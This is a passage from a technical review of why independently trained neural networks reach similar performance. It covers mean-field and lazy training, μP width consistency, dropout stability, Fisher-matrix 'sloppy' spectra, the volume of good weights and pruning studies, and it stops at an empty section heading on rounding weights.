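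If the sum is divided by N instead, the random starting output is only about 1/√N in size and disappears in a wide network. Each neuron also has to move further to change the output by the same amount. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and moving any neuron by δ changes its contribution by δ. Raising the output by 1 then takes a move of 0.01 per neuron when dividing by √N = 100, but a move of 1 per neuron when dividing by N. With √N, the neurons respond to inputs almost as they did at random initialization, while with N they can develop new responses, which researchers call feature learning.

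Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called training in which the weights barely move "lazy". They showed that it results from the choice of scaling and can occur in almost any model with adjustable parameters, including small ones. They also found that convolutional networks for image classification performed worse when trained lazily, and no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training was unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks. Lee and colleagues had found close agreement between real networks and their linear versions, but later evidence favors Chizat and colleagues' conclusion for ordinary training. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), networks of finite width start to depart from the kernel limit after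 a few training steps. The kernel shows exactly how millions of negligible changes add up to a large one, but the mean-field limit is the better model of why trained networks agree.

### Tests on deep networks

For deep networks, the counterpart of dividing by N is the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for how starting weights and step sizes should change with width so that even an infinitely wide network learns features. Such rules only relate networks of different widths to one another. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that one can always choose the constants to make μP and the standard rules coincide at one particular width.

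In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained μP networks of many widths and compared their logits on individual test items. Logits are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The table gives the widths at which the training loss roughly stopped depending on width.

| Task | Network | Training | Approximate width |
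|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small pictures | ResNet | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet | four passes, with altered copies of the pictures | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, a language-modeling text | Transformer | one pass | 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range people use in practice. As the width grew, the logits also came closer to those of the widest network, and neighboring widths differed less. This agreement is much stronger than an equal score because it holds for each item. Vyas and colleagues did not find this agreement when they scaled their networks for the kernel limit.

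They also checked the distribution of neurons directly. In the last block of their CIFAR-5m networks, the summed inputs to the neurons had a bell-shaped distribution before training and a clearly different one afterwards. The trained distribution was nearly the same at every width they plotted. The mean-field account predicts this, although its original theorem covers only one hidden layer.

The remaining differences between seeds behaved like averaging errors. The variance of the output across seeds fell in inverse proportion to the width, so a network four times as wide has a quarter of the variance and half the typical deviation. Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces this variance, but an average of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues called this shortfall the bias of narrow width. Narrow networks from different seeds can thus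 have the same score partly because they all fall short in the same way. In a simplified version of the problem, the shortfall arose because narrow networks had more of the task in combinations that gradient descent learns slowly.

The agreement across widths broke down on harder tasks. On ImageNet and in language modeling, networks of all widths had the same loss early in training, but the narrower a network was, the sooner it fell behind. After two passes over ImageNet or one over Wikitext-103, the excess loss scaled as a power of the width N, with an exponent that depended on the task. This scaling differed significantly from the 1/N that mean-field theory predicts for small corrections, so the theory doesn't describe late training well at these widths.

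Repeated training on the same data caused further deviations. With 200,000 pictures, neither the variance nor the bias of the training loss reached zero at the largest widths, though both came close to zero on test data. With 50,000 pictures, half of them wrongly labeled, the variance was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wide ones. As expected, averaging works less well on random labels because they contain no common signal.

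*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compares trained networks of finite width with infinite-width theory. Under μP, the predictions of a network of width N fluctuate by about 1/√N around the infinite-width values, and the trained networks stayed close to the theoretical curves. The deviations become substantial when the width is comparable to the number of training examples.

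Another test is to tune the step size on a narrow network and use it on a wide one, which should work if the two train alike. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) notes that this worked for language models on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. However, *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes the transfer as only approximate even at fairly large widths, though the errors shrink as models widen. These results are weaker evidence than those of Vyas and colleagues, because two networks can have the same best step size and still give different answers.

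Depth also complicates the idea of a common distribution. The weights of a second-layer neuron apply to the outputs of its own network's first-layer neurons, so they cannot be compared directly with the weights in another network. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) models each layer's weights as random draws from a learned distribution, after a rotation that depends on the previous layer. In the simplest version, only the covariances of the weights, which measure how they vary together, affect the output. This version is too restrictive for trained networks in general, but it holds approximately for some designs that build in prior knowledge and learn fewer weights.

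### Removing half the neurons

If an output is a mean of many similar contributions, one from each neuron, half of the neurons should give nearly the same mean as all of them. If the contributions have standard deviation 1, deleting a random half of N neurons and doubling the weight of the rest typically changes the output by about 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. This is less than the typical difference of 0.014 between two separate networks of that size, because all of the smaller network's neurons come from the original.

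In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) defined a network as dropout stable if one can switch off at least half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the others with little increase in loss. (Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons.) Only one suitable selection of neurons needs to exist. Networks with 32 filters per layer, trained without dropout on handwritten digits, were fairly stable in this sense when the researchers tried 20 random selections and kept the best.

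Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, used the mean-field limit to prove a stronger result, which holds for any selection of neurons made without looking at the trained weights. For one hidden layer and small enough training steps, removing all but M neurons changes the loss by at most about a constant times √(log M / M), however many neurons there were originally. The square-root term is 0.12 when M is 400 and 0.037 when M is 6,400. The proof for deeper networks also needs M to be much larger than the number of inputs, and it keeps the first and last layers fixed at their random starting values.

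In experiments that trained all layers, removing half of the 12,800 neurons in each layer raised the classification error by 0.35% for a two-layer network on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, the increase was 1% for a three-layer network and 3.6% for a four-layer one. The loss of accuracy shrank quickly with width in every case, but deeper networks lost more accuracy at the same width.

Dropout stability also implies that very different solutions are connected in weight space, even if the straight line between them crosses a barrier. The proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues describes the route. For a single hidden layer, it works as follows:

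1. Shift the output of network A onto half of its neurons, so that the other half no longer affects the output.
2. Change the idle neurons, at no cost, into the working half of network B.
3. Move the outgoing weights gradually from A's neurons to B's. The loss never exceeds that of the worse half, because the loss is a convex function of these weights.
4. Put the neurons in B's order, using the idle ones as spare room, and bring back the rest of B.

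Shevchenko and Mondelli tested such a path between two networks with 3,200 neurons per layer. The networks' initial weights came from distributions of different shapes, and their final weights also had different distributions, so neither network was a reordering of the other. The error stayed roughly constant along the path. Spare neurons can thus connect two good networks even when their weights follow different distributions.

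Not all good networks are connected in this way. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a data set for which some perfect solutions are disconnected, even though two neurons can solve the task. Dropout stability is therefore a property of the solutions that training tends to find, not a consequence of having many weights.

### The spin-glass account

An older explanation treated the weights, rather than the neurons, as the many similar parts. Researchers in the early years of the field had noticed that repeated training runs of larger networks gave very similar test performance. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) tried to explain this with a model from physics in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*.

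The output of a deep network can be written as a sum over paths from the inputs to the output. Each path contributes its input value multiplied by all the weights along it, or zero if any neuron on the path is inactive. A network with 100 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 30,100 weights but 100 million paths. This is an extreme case of premise 1, a sum of very many contributions.

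To analyze the sum, they assumed that every path has its own independent random input and is equally likely to be active. They also assumed that a much smaller set of distinct weights could replace the full set with little loss of accuracy (redundancy), and that these weights are spread almost evenly over the network (uniformity). If the average squared weight is also held fixed, the loss has the same mathematical form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions.

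Mathematicians had already shown that, in a large system, nearly all local minima of that energy fall in a narrow band just above the lowest possible value, and that the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with size. If networks behave the same way, two runs would stop at different minima with almost the same loss. Choromanska and colleagues found similar behavior in simulations of real networks, where the chance of ending in a poor minimum fell quickly as the networks grew.

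The independence assumption is the weak point. In the example above, it replaces 100 input values, each shared by a million paths, with 100 million separate random values. In a real network, whether a path is active also depends on the input and the weights. The paper acknowledges that the connection relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". Shevchenko and Mondelli call the assumptions strong, and Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the result as proved only in idealized settings. Kuditipudi and colleagues also cite later proofs that most neural networks have local minima worse than the best solution, though such minima could still be rare in the regions training reaches.

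Even if its assumptions held, the spin-glass account would explain less than the mean-field limit, because it describes only the value of the loss. Two networks with losses in the same band could still make errors on different inputs.

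## Stiff and soft directions in weight space

Besides averaging, separately trained networks can agree through compensation, where changes in some weights offset changes in others. How much compensation is possible depends on how sensitive the output is to combinations of weights. The Fisher information matrix measures this sensitivity and so defines exactly how relevant each combination is to the output.

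### One weight and combinations of weights

At the end of training, the loss is at or near a minimum. Its rate of change with each weight is then about zero, so a small change to the weights affects it only at second order:

ΔL ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ Δwᵢ Δwⱼ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The output's own rates of change, gᵢ(x) for input x and weight i, are generally not zero. If the loss is half the average squared error and the network fits every example exactly, H equals the Fisher information matrix:

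Fᵢⱼ = average over inputs x of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)

For a network that outputs probabilities, gᵢ is the rate of change of a label's log-probability, and the average also runs over labels sampled from the network's own output probabilities. Replacing H with F in the first formula then gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

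Changing weight i by δ and leaving the others alone raises the loss by ½Fᵢᵢδ², so the diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ is the relevance of that weight on its own. A combination of weights is a direction in weight space. For N weights, F has N eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions whose effects on the loss add up. Moving a distance d along one of them raises the loss by ½λd², where the eigenvalue λ is the relevance of that combination. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones soft. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the weights can move a thousand times as far along its eigenvector for the same increase in loss.

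Suppose an output is the sum of N weights, as in the earlier example with four. Every gᵢ is 1, so every entry of F is 1. The diagonal entries are equal, so each weight is equally relevant on its own. But combinations of weights differ greatly in relevance. One eigenvalue of F is N, for moving all the weights together, and the other N − 1 are zero, for changes that leave the sum the same.

However, equal diagonal entries do not imply soft directions. Suppose each of 1,000 weights multiplies its own input before the sum, and the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and pairwise correlation c. The stiffest combination of weights then has eigenvalue 1 + 999c, and all the others have eigenvalue 1 − c. If c = 0, every eigenvalue is 1, so no direction is softer than another. The plain sum corresponds to c = 1, where all the inputs are the same.

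| Correlation c | Each diagonal entry | Stiffest eigenvalue | The other 999 eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 300.7 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, no combination of weights is softer than a single weight, and changing one weight cannot compensate for changing another. Testing the weights one at a time would not distinguish the three cases. Adding random noise to all the weights, as in the tests on language models described later, does the same average damage in each case, because that damage depends on the average eigenvalue, which always equals the average diagonal entry.

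### Sloppy models

Physicists and biologists found very unequal eigenvalues when they fitted models with many unknown constants to data. They call such models "sloppy" and their soft directions "sloppy directions". A simple example is a signal that is the sum of two exponential decays, with rates of 1 and 1.2 per second. Raising both rates makes the signal fade faster, but raising one and lowering the other hardly changes it. If we add up the effects over all times, the diagonal entries of F are 0.25 and 0.14, while the eigenvalues are 0.39 and 0.0023. One combination of the rates is about 170 times as stiff as the other, although changing either rate alone has a similar effect.

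With more exponentials, the data determine almost none of the individual rates. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) note that any one rate can change without limit as long as the others adjust. They write that the eigenvalues of sloppy models typically fall by a roughly constant factor from one to the next, with no clear boundary between stiff and soft directions.

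In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) describe a model of how cells respond to a growth factor, with 48 constants fitted to 68 data points. Its eigenvalues span a factor of more than a million. Such models can still make precise predictions, because fitting all the constants together leaves only errors along soft directions. Measuring each constant separately gives independent errors, which generally have a stiff component, so the predictions can be worse even if the individual values are more accurate. Fitting a plane to data is not sloppy, because all the eigenvalues are about the same size.

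Two trained networks can have very different weights and still make similar predictions if the weights differ along soft directions. This holds only for inputs whose predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of weights as those for the training data.

### The spectrum of a trained image classifier

In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) measured the eigenvalues of a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights. They trained it to 100% accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, the standard set of small images in ten classes.

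The full Fisher matrix of this network has 73 billion entries. Bauer and colleagues avoided computing it by using 1,500 pictures with ten possible labels each, which give 15,000 lists of rates, one for each picture and label. Multiplying every pair of lists together gives a 15,000 by 15,000 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix estimated from those pictures. The neural tangent kernel also adds up products of rates over the weights.

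The trained network had only a handful of large eigenvalues, as many as there are classes. The rest formed a long tail with a density close to 1/λ, which means that about as many eigenvalues lay between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.001 and 0.01, and so on downward. This pattern held over many factors of ten and thousands of dimensions, and the estimated spectrum stabilized as Bauer and colleagues used more pictures. They found no obvious limit to how soft the directions become, but their estimate can't show more than 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so it provides little information about the softest 255,000 directions.

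Counting constraints would not have predicted so much softness, because the 500,000 that the training pictures impose outnumber this network's weights.

The tail also depends on what the network has learned. Early in training, more of the eigenvalues were moderate in size, and they moved into the soft tail as training went on. Bauer and colleagues then shuffled the labels, so that a picture's label had nothing to do with its content, and trained the network again. It still reached perfect performance on the training pictures, but it had more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the smallest ones. A network that memorizes unrelated labels depends on more combinations of its weights than one that learns a rule shared by many pictures.

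Confidence on the training pictures is not enough to produce the soft tail. When a classifier gives its chosen label a probability near 1, small changes to its raw scores hardly affect the probabilities, which shrinks the Fisher matrix. But the shuffled run also ended with a loss near zero, and it did not have the soft tail.

### Wide variation with near-optimal performance

Bauer and colleagues write mainly about biology, where individuals of a species can have very different proteins or connections between neurons and still function well. One of their examples is a circuit of three types of neurons in the crab's stomach that generates a feeding rhythm. Their model has 20 parameters, which set the number of each kind of ion channel in each type of neuron. They measured performance by how close the rhythm's period came to a target. The eigenvalues spanned a factor of about 10¹⁰ and were spread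 almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Some combinations of parameters can therefore vary about 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm.

In a model network of 100 neurons that feed back into one another, only about 100 of the eigenvalues for the 10,000 internal connections are clearly above zero, because adjusting the output weights can cancel changes in the other directions. Even those 100 eigenvalues span roughly five orders of magnitude, so some directions are soft without being exactly redundant.

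To see how much variation is possible, Bauer and colleagues imagined a population whose parameters vary as widely as they can for a given average performance. They measured this spread by its entropy. The population with the highest entropy follows the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for systems at a temperature T, with performance in place of negative energy.

Close to the optimum, a combination with eigenvalue λ then has a standard deviation of √(T/λ). Because soft combinations vary more than stiff ones, each combination lowers average performance by the same amount, T/2. With N parameters, the total reduction is NT/2. For a given entropy, T is proportional to the geometric mean of the eigenvalues (the N-th root of their product).

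If 20 eigenvalues are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 10¹⁰, their geometric mean is 100,000 times smaller than the largest. The same entropy therefore reduces performance 100,000 times less than it would if every combination were as stiff as the stiffest one. If N grows and each eigenvalue is still smaller than the one before it by the same factor, the drop in performance approaches zero even though the entropy per parameter stays constant, so the weights can vary widely while performance stays nearly optimal. If the range of the eigenvalues stops growing, the drop does not approach zero.

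This result describes the area around one optimum, where the second-order formula holds. The formula is least reliable along soft directions, where the second-order term is so small that higher-order terms determine how far the weights can move. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that the formula greatly overestimated the uncertainty of one prediction of their growth-factor model. They also found that the region of good settings was narrow and strongly curved, so they had to recompute the stiff and soft directions as they moved through it. Speck and Shepard's language models can't be two points in one population of this kind, because there is a high barrier on the straight line between them. The result explains why each network's weights can change considerably with little effect on performance, but not why training from different seeds finds equally good networks.

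### Paths through prediction space

One answer is that networks that train well pass through similar predictions during training, whatever their weights. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 2,296 training configurations. They varied the architecture, size, optimizer, step size, data augmentation and other settings, and used ten random seeds. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

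They represented each model by the probabilities it gave to every label for every training image, rather than by its weights. This prediction space has 450,000 dimensions. They measured the distances between models in this space and looked for a map with fewer dimensions that preserved them. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure of the distances, and 50 captured 98%. For predictions on test images, the figures were 63% and 95%.

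The architecture made the biggest difference to a network's path, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Networks with different starting weights took very similar paths. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the others' path when they trained on the correct labels.

These numbers describe whole training paths, and much of the distance between the models is the distance between untrained and well-trained ones. Two networks can be close on such a map at the end of training and still label some pictures differently. The shared path is therefore strong evidence that networks trained from different seeds learn in the same order, but weaker evidence about how closely their final answers agree.

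The older sloppy models have narrow sets of possible predictions because they are inflexible. A sum of decaying exponentials, for example, can't produce a wave. Deep networks can fit even random labels, so inflexibility can't explain their narrow paths. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, the 2025 follow-up by Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, attributes the narrowness to the task.

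In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so gᵢ(x) is just the input xᵢ and the Fisher matrix is the correlation matrix of the inputs. In images, neighboring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount hardly changes the output. The soft directions of the weights are thus the directions in which the data barely vary. Mao and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of such correlation matrices fall steeply for pictures, text and sounds.

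Gradient descent reduces error along the stiff directions first. Each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − αλ, where α is the step size and λ is that direction's eigenvalue. If αλ is 0.5, 0.1% of the error remains after ten steps, but if αλ is 0.0005, 99.5% remains. All runs therefore move quickly along the same few directions and hardly move along the rest.

How narrow the set of paths is depends on how steeply the data's eigenvalues fall, how large the true weights are relative to the starting weights, and how many steps training takes. Larger starting weights spread the paths out more, which fits Das and colleagues' finding that the size of the starting weights affected accuracy under plain SGD.

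It is less certain how far this carries over to deep networks. Linear networks trained on the same pictures followed paths similar to those of deep ones, but did not fit the data perfectly. Bauer and colleagues' shuffled run also shows that the relation between inputs and labels matters as well as the inputs themselves, because the spectrum became less soft when only the labels changed.

### The volume of good weights

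Another measure of the weights' freedom is the volume of weight space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. When the second-order formula holds, this region is an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/λ) from its center along each eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Each stiff or soft direction contributes a factor of √ε to the volume, so N constrained directions give a volume proportional to ε^(N/2). With six constrained directions, reducing ε by a factor of 100 reduces the volume by a factor of a million. With four constrained directions and two completely free ones, the volume falls by a factor of only 10,000.

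Watanabe's singular learning theory extends this to cases where the second-order formula fails. The volume then shrinks roughly as ε^k, where k is the learning coefficient. For ordinary statistical models, k is half the number of parameters (*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, 2024). Neural networks are singular, meaning their Fisher matrix has zero eigenvalues at some points, and k can be much smaller. For instance, a loss of w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at its minimum, so the weight looks free under the second-order formula. But the loss stays below ε only if w is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so k is 1/4, halfway between the values for a free weight (0) and an ordinary one (1/2).

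*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes k as a measure of how broad a basin is, and the theory predicts that networks favor solutions with a low k. If two solutions have the same loss but one has k = 2 and the other k = 3, the region around the first is about 100 times as large at a tolerance of 0.01, and 10,000 times as large at 0.0001, other things being equal. A Bayesian learner, which chooses weights in proportion to how well they explain the data and how probable they were beforehand, would increasingly prefer the first solution as data accumulate. This would help explain why different seeds find equally good solutions, if training behaves enough like Bayesian learning.

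In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) tried to measure the volume directly. They estimated the probability that weights drawn from a network's random starting distribution would fall in the region around its trained weights where it behaves nearly the same, meaning an average KL divergence below 0.01. From the trained weights, they moved in random directions until the divergence reached this limit, then combined the distances into a volume. Most of the volume comes from rare directions in which this distance is very long, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore sampled soft directions more often, using the Adam optimizer's records of past gradient sizes.

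For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. Such a small probability does not mean that every weight needs fine tuning. If each weight had to fall in a range that holds a tenth of its starting distribution, which is a generous tolerance, the chance of all of them doing so would already be one in 10^31,000,000.

The volume estimate corresponds to nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, but a standard 32-bit number holds only about seven. So either the estimate is far too low or many of the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimate is to the true value, and their method is much more likely to underestimate the volume than to overestimate it. The estimate also covers only the region around one trained network, and other good networks have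 their own regions.

Comparing the volumes of different networks is more informative than the absolute number. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an extra term that pushed it to do badly on held-out pictures. Both fitted the training data, but the second generalized worse and had a smaller volume. This agrees with the volume hypothesis, that training tends to find solutions that occupy a lot of weight space and that these generalize well. If so, networks trained from different seeds get similar test scores because they reach these high-volume solutions. The evidence is still limited, and Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version, in which training samples solutions exactly as a Bayesian learner would, is probably false.

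Their results also differ from singular learning theory in one respect. The volume scaled roughly as the tolerance to the power N/2, as it would for a model with no free directions, whereas other researchers have measured much smaller learning coefficients. They suggest the difference may arise because they measured behavior instead of loss, or because they used the starting distribution. The sampling may also contribute, because a random direction nearly always includes some stiff components, which limit how far the weights can move even if many other directions are free.

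### Rescaling the weights

All the eigenvalues and volumes above depend on how one writes down the weights. For example, a neuron with a single incoming weight a and an outgoing weight v has output v · max(0, ax). At x = 1 and a = v = 1, the output's rates of change with respect to a and v are both 1, and the eigenvalues of F are 2 and 0. Dividing a by 10 and multiplying v by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but the rates become 10 and 0.1, the larger eigenvalue becomes 100.01, and the relevance of a grows a hundredfold.

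*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this symmetry to argue against the idea that soft, or "flat", minima generalize better. It proves that if the Hessian of a network with one hidden layer of such neurons is not zero, there is an exactly equivalent network whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as one likes. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can be made large at the same time.

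They also proved that the region of nearly constant loss around any such minimum has infinite volume. Rescaling maps a small box of good weights to another box of equally good weights. If the two layers have different numbers of weights, rescaling can make the box arbitrarily large. If they have the same number, it produces infinitely many separate boxes of the same size. Scherlis and Belrose also found infinite volumes in practice, which is one reason they used the distribution of starting weights, whose total probability is 1.

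The same problem arises in sloppy models. Transtrum and colleagues point out that expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes the corresponding row and column of F by a factor of 1,000. The factor of 10¹⁰ for the crab circuit thus depends on measuring the circuit in numbers of ion channels, and it could be different in other units.

Their reply comes from information geometry, which measures the distance between models by how much their predictions differ. A model's possible predictions form a surface whose widths do not depend on the names or units of the parameters. For sloppy models, these widths also shrink by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next, so the surface resembles a long, narrow and very thin ribbon. Taking logarithms of the parameters also helps, because a change of units only shifts each logarithm by a constant. The square roots of the eigenvalues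 then approximate the widths well. The objection does not affect the training paths that Mao and colleagues mapped, because those paths lie in prediction space.

A similar fix works for the neuron above. If we measure relevance by relative changes, multiplying each rate by its weight, both values are 1 and the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, before and after rescaling. But a weight of zero always gets a relevance of zero, even if changing it would matter.

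*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives a more general method. The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on a rule for measuring distances between weights, which people usually leave unstated. Converting this rule along with the weights when the coordinates change keeps the eigenvalues the same. But the method covers only new coordinates for the same network. The network with the rescaled neuron is a different point in the same weight space, and Kristiadi and colleagues leave such symmetries to others.

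Other researchers treat all equivalent weight settings as a single point and measure sensitivity only between points that compute different functions. In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) showed that, under certain conditions, low sensitivity of this kind limits how much small changes in the input affect the output, and used this result to derive bounds on the error for new data. The bounds assume a perfect fit to the training data and other conditions that may not hold for large networks, but they use a measure of sensitivity that stays the same when the weights are rescaled without changing the function.

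A continuous symmetry such as rescaling keeps the loss exactly constant, so it adds directions with an eigenvalue of zero, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The six-weight network has two such directions, one for each neuron. The soft tail that Bauer and colleagues found consists of small but nonzero eigenvalues, so rescaling symmetries alone cannot explain it.

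## What happens when weights are removed, rounded or randomly changed

The eigenvalues in the previous section describe the effect of very small changes to the weights. A blunter test of whether any single weight dominates is to make large changes to a trained network and measure the damage. Engineers routinely make such changes to save memory and computing time, by deleting weights (pruning) or storing them with fewer digits (quantization). Researchers have also added random noise to all the weights of a model.

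For language models, the usual measure of damage is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

### Removing weights

Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ, so by the second-order formula the loss rises by about ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². In 1989, Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla used this estimate in a pruning method called optimal brain damage. It deletes the weights whose removal should raise the loss least, retrains the network and repeats. They used it to shrink a network for reading handwritten digits to about a quarter of its weights. In 2013, Misha Denil and colleagues showed that, in the best case, they could predict more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest without losing accuracy. The predicted weights may still have mattered, because the network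 ran with their predicted values rather than without them.

The estimated damage from deleting a weight depends on the weight's size as well as its sensitivity Hᵢᵢ. Suppose that every weight is equally sensitive, that the damage from each deletion adds up, and that the weights follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Deleting a random half removes half of the total squared weight, while deleting the smallest half removes only 7%. Deleting at random therefore does about seven times as much estimated damage. So a network can tolerate heavy pruning even if every weight affects its output.

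Jaiswal and colleagues found that pretrained transformers, the standard design for language models, tolerate the loss of 30–50% of their weights without retraining (cited in Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). Performance collapses once the share removed passes a sharp threshold.

A weight's size alone can be a poor guide to whether it can be removed, because its effect also depends on the input it multiplies. Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input. SparseGPT, from the same year, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) compares both methods with deleting the smallest weights, using several models. Deleting the smallest weights gave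 the highest perplexity, often far above that of the unpruned model, while Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity close to the original for most models. Falcon 7B was an exception, as its perplexity rose from 19.93 to 85.68 even with Wanda.

The choice of which weights to remove matters less if training continues. *Fantastic Weights and How to Find Them* (Nowak, Grooten et al., 2023) compared several rules for making this choice in networks that had only a fraction of the possible connections, with some repeatedly deleted and others grown during training. In about 7,000 runs, mostly with image classifiers, most rules gave similar accuracy. When very few connections remained, the simplest rule, deleting the smallest weights, usually did best. The best rules also tended to pick similar weights.

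If all weights mattered equally when deleted, the rule for choosing which ones to delete would never make a difference. These results therefore rule out a strict reading of the premise that no contribution is much larger than the others. They fit a looser reading, in which weights vary widely in importance but a large share of them can be deleted with little effect on performance.

Removing whole layers does more damage. *PIP* (2025) tested this on OPT-1.3B, a language model with 24 layers and a perplexity of 16.9. Removing three layers raised the perplexity to 20.4, removing five to 38.7, and removing seven to 98.9. Training afterwards can repair much of the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) describes models that lost 30–50% of their weights, in whole layers, before being trained as text encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers for tasks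 such as search. Their performance suffered little, and it fell sharply only when the number of remaining weights approached one billion. The two results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but they suggest that the remaining layers can take over much of the work after further training.

### Redundancy and width

If a task needed a fixed number of weights, widening a network would only add weights it didn't need. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models*, tested this by training networks of different widths and then deleting the smallest weights in each layer, 2% at a time and without retraining, until accuracy dropped by 5%. The table shows their results for networks that read handwritten digits. The last column gives the share of its weights each network would have needed if they all relied on the same number of weights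 as the standard-width network.

| Width relative to standard | Weights | Share needed | Number needed | Share needed if the number were fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 16,900 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 63,700 | 91.0% |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,300 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 621,800 | 6.0% |

The largest network has 81 times as many weights as the smallest and needs 37 times as many. Even after pruning, it is bigger than the unpruned network of width 2. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the share of weights needed was between 53% and 55% at all widths from 0.1 to 2. Schoots and colleagues note that deleting the smallest weights is unlikely to produce the smallest possible working network, so the true shares could be lower.

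Networks that spread their computation over all their weights would behave this way. If an output is the sum of N similar contributions, deleting a tenth of them reduces it by about a tenth whatever N is. A network of any size can therefore lose about the same fraction of its weights, but a large one can't be cut down to a fixed number. This is consistent with Shevchenko and Mondelli's result that a fixed number of neurons is enough, because they scaled up the remaining neurons to make up for the missing ones, while Schoots and colleagues left the remaining weights unchanged.

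In *Frivolous Units*, the published version of the study of repeated units mentioned earlier, Casper, Boix and colleagues looked at whole neurons in networks from a quarter to four times the standard width. They called neurons prunable if deleting them at random left at least 80% of the predicted labels unchanged, and redundant if their activity was nearly a weighted sum of the activity of others. In ImageNet classifiers, each doubling of width multiplied the number of prunable neurons by 3.2 to 3.9, and the number of redundant ones by 1.8 to 2.2. In most of their other networks, at least one of the two kinds also more than doubled. The remaining neurons increased less than twofold, so wider networks have more spare neurons but also use more neurons.

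Which kind of spare neuron appears depends on the starting weights. In AlexNet, an image classifier, small starting weights led to more prunable neurons and larger ones to more redundant neurons. A redundant neuron can still be necessary. Suppose we replace a neuron whose outgoing weight is 1 with two identical copies whose outgoing weights are 10 and −9. The output is unchanged, and either copy alone carries all the information. But deleting the first copy changes the contribution from 1 times the neuron's activity to −9 times. Casper and colleagues used this kind of construction to show that a network can have many redundant neurons and no prunable ones.

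### Rounding every weight

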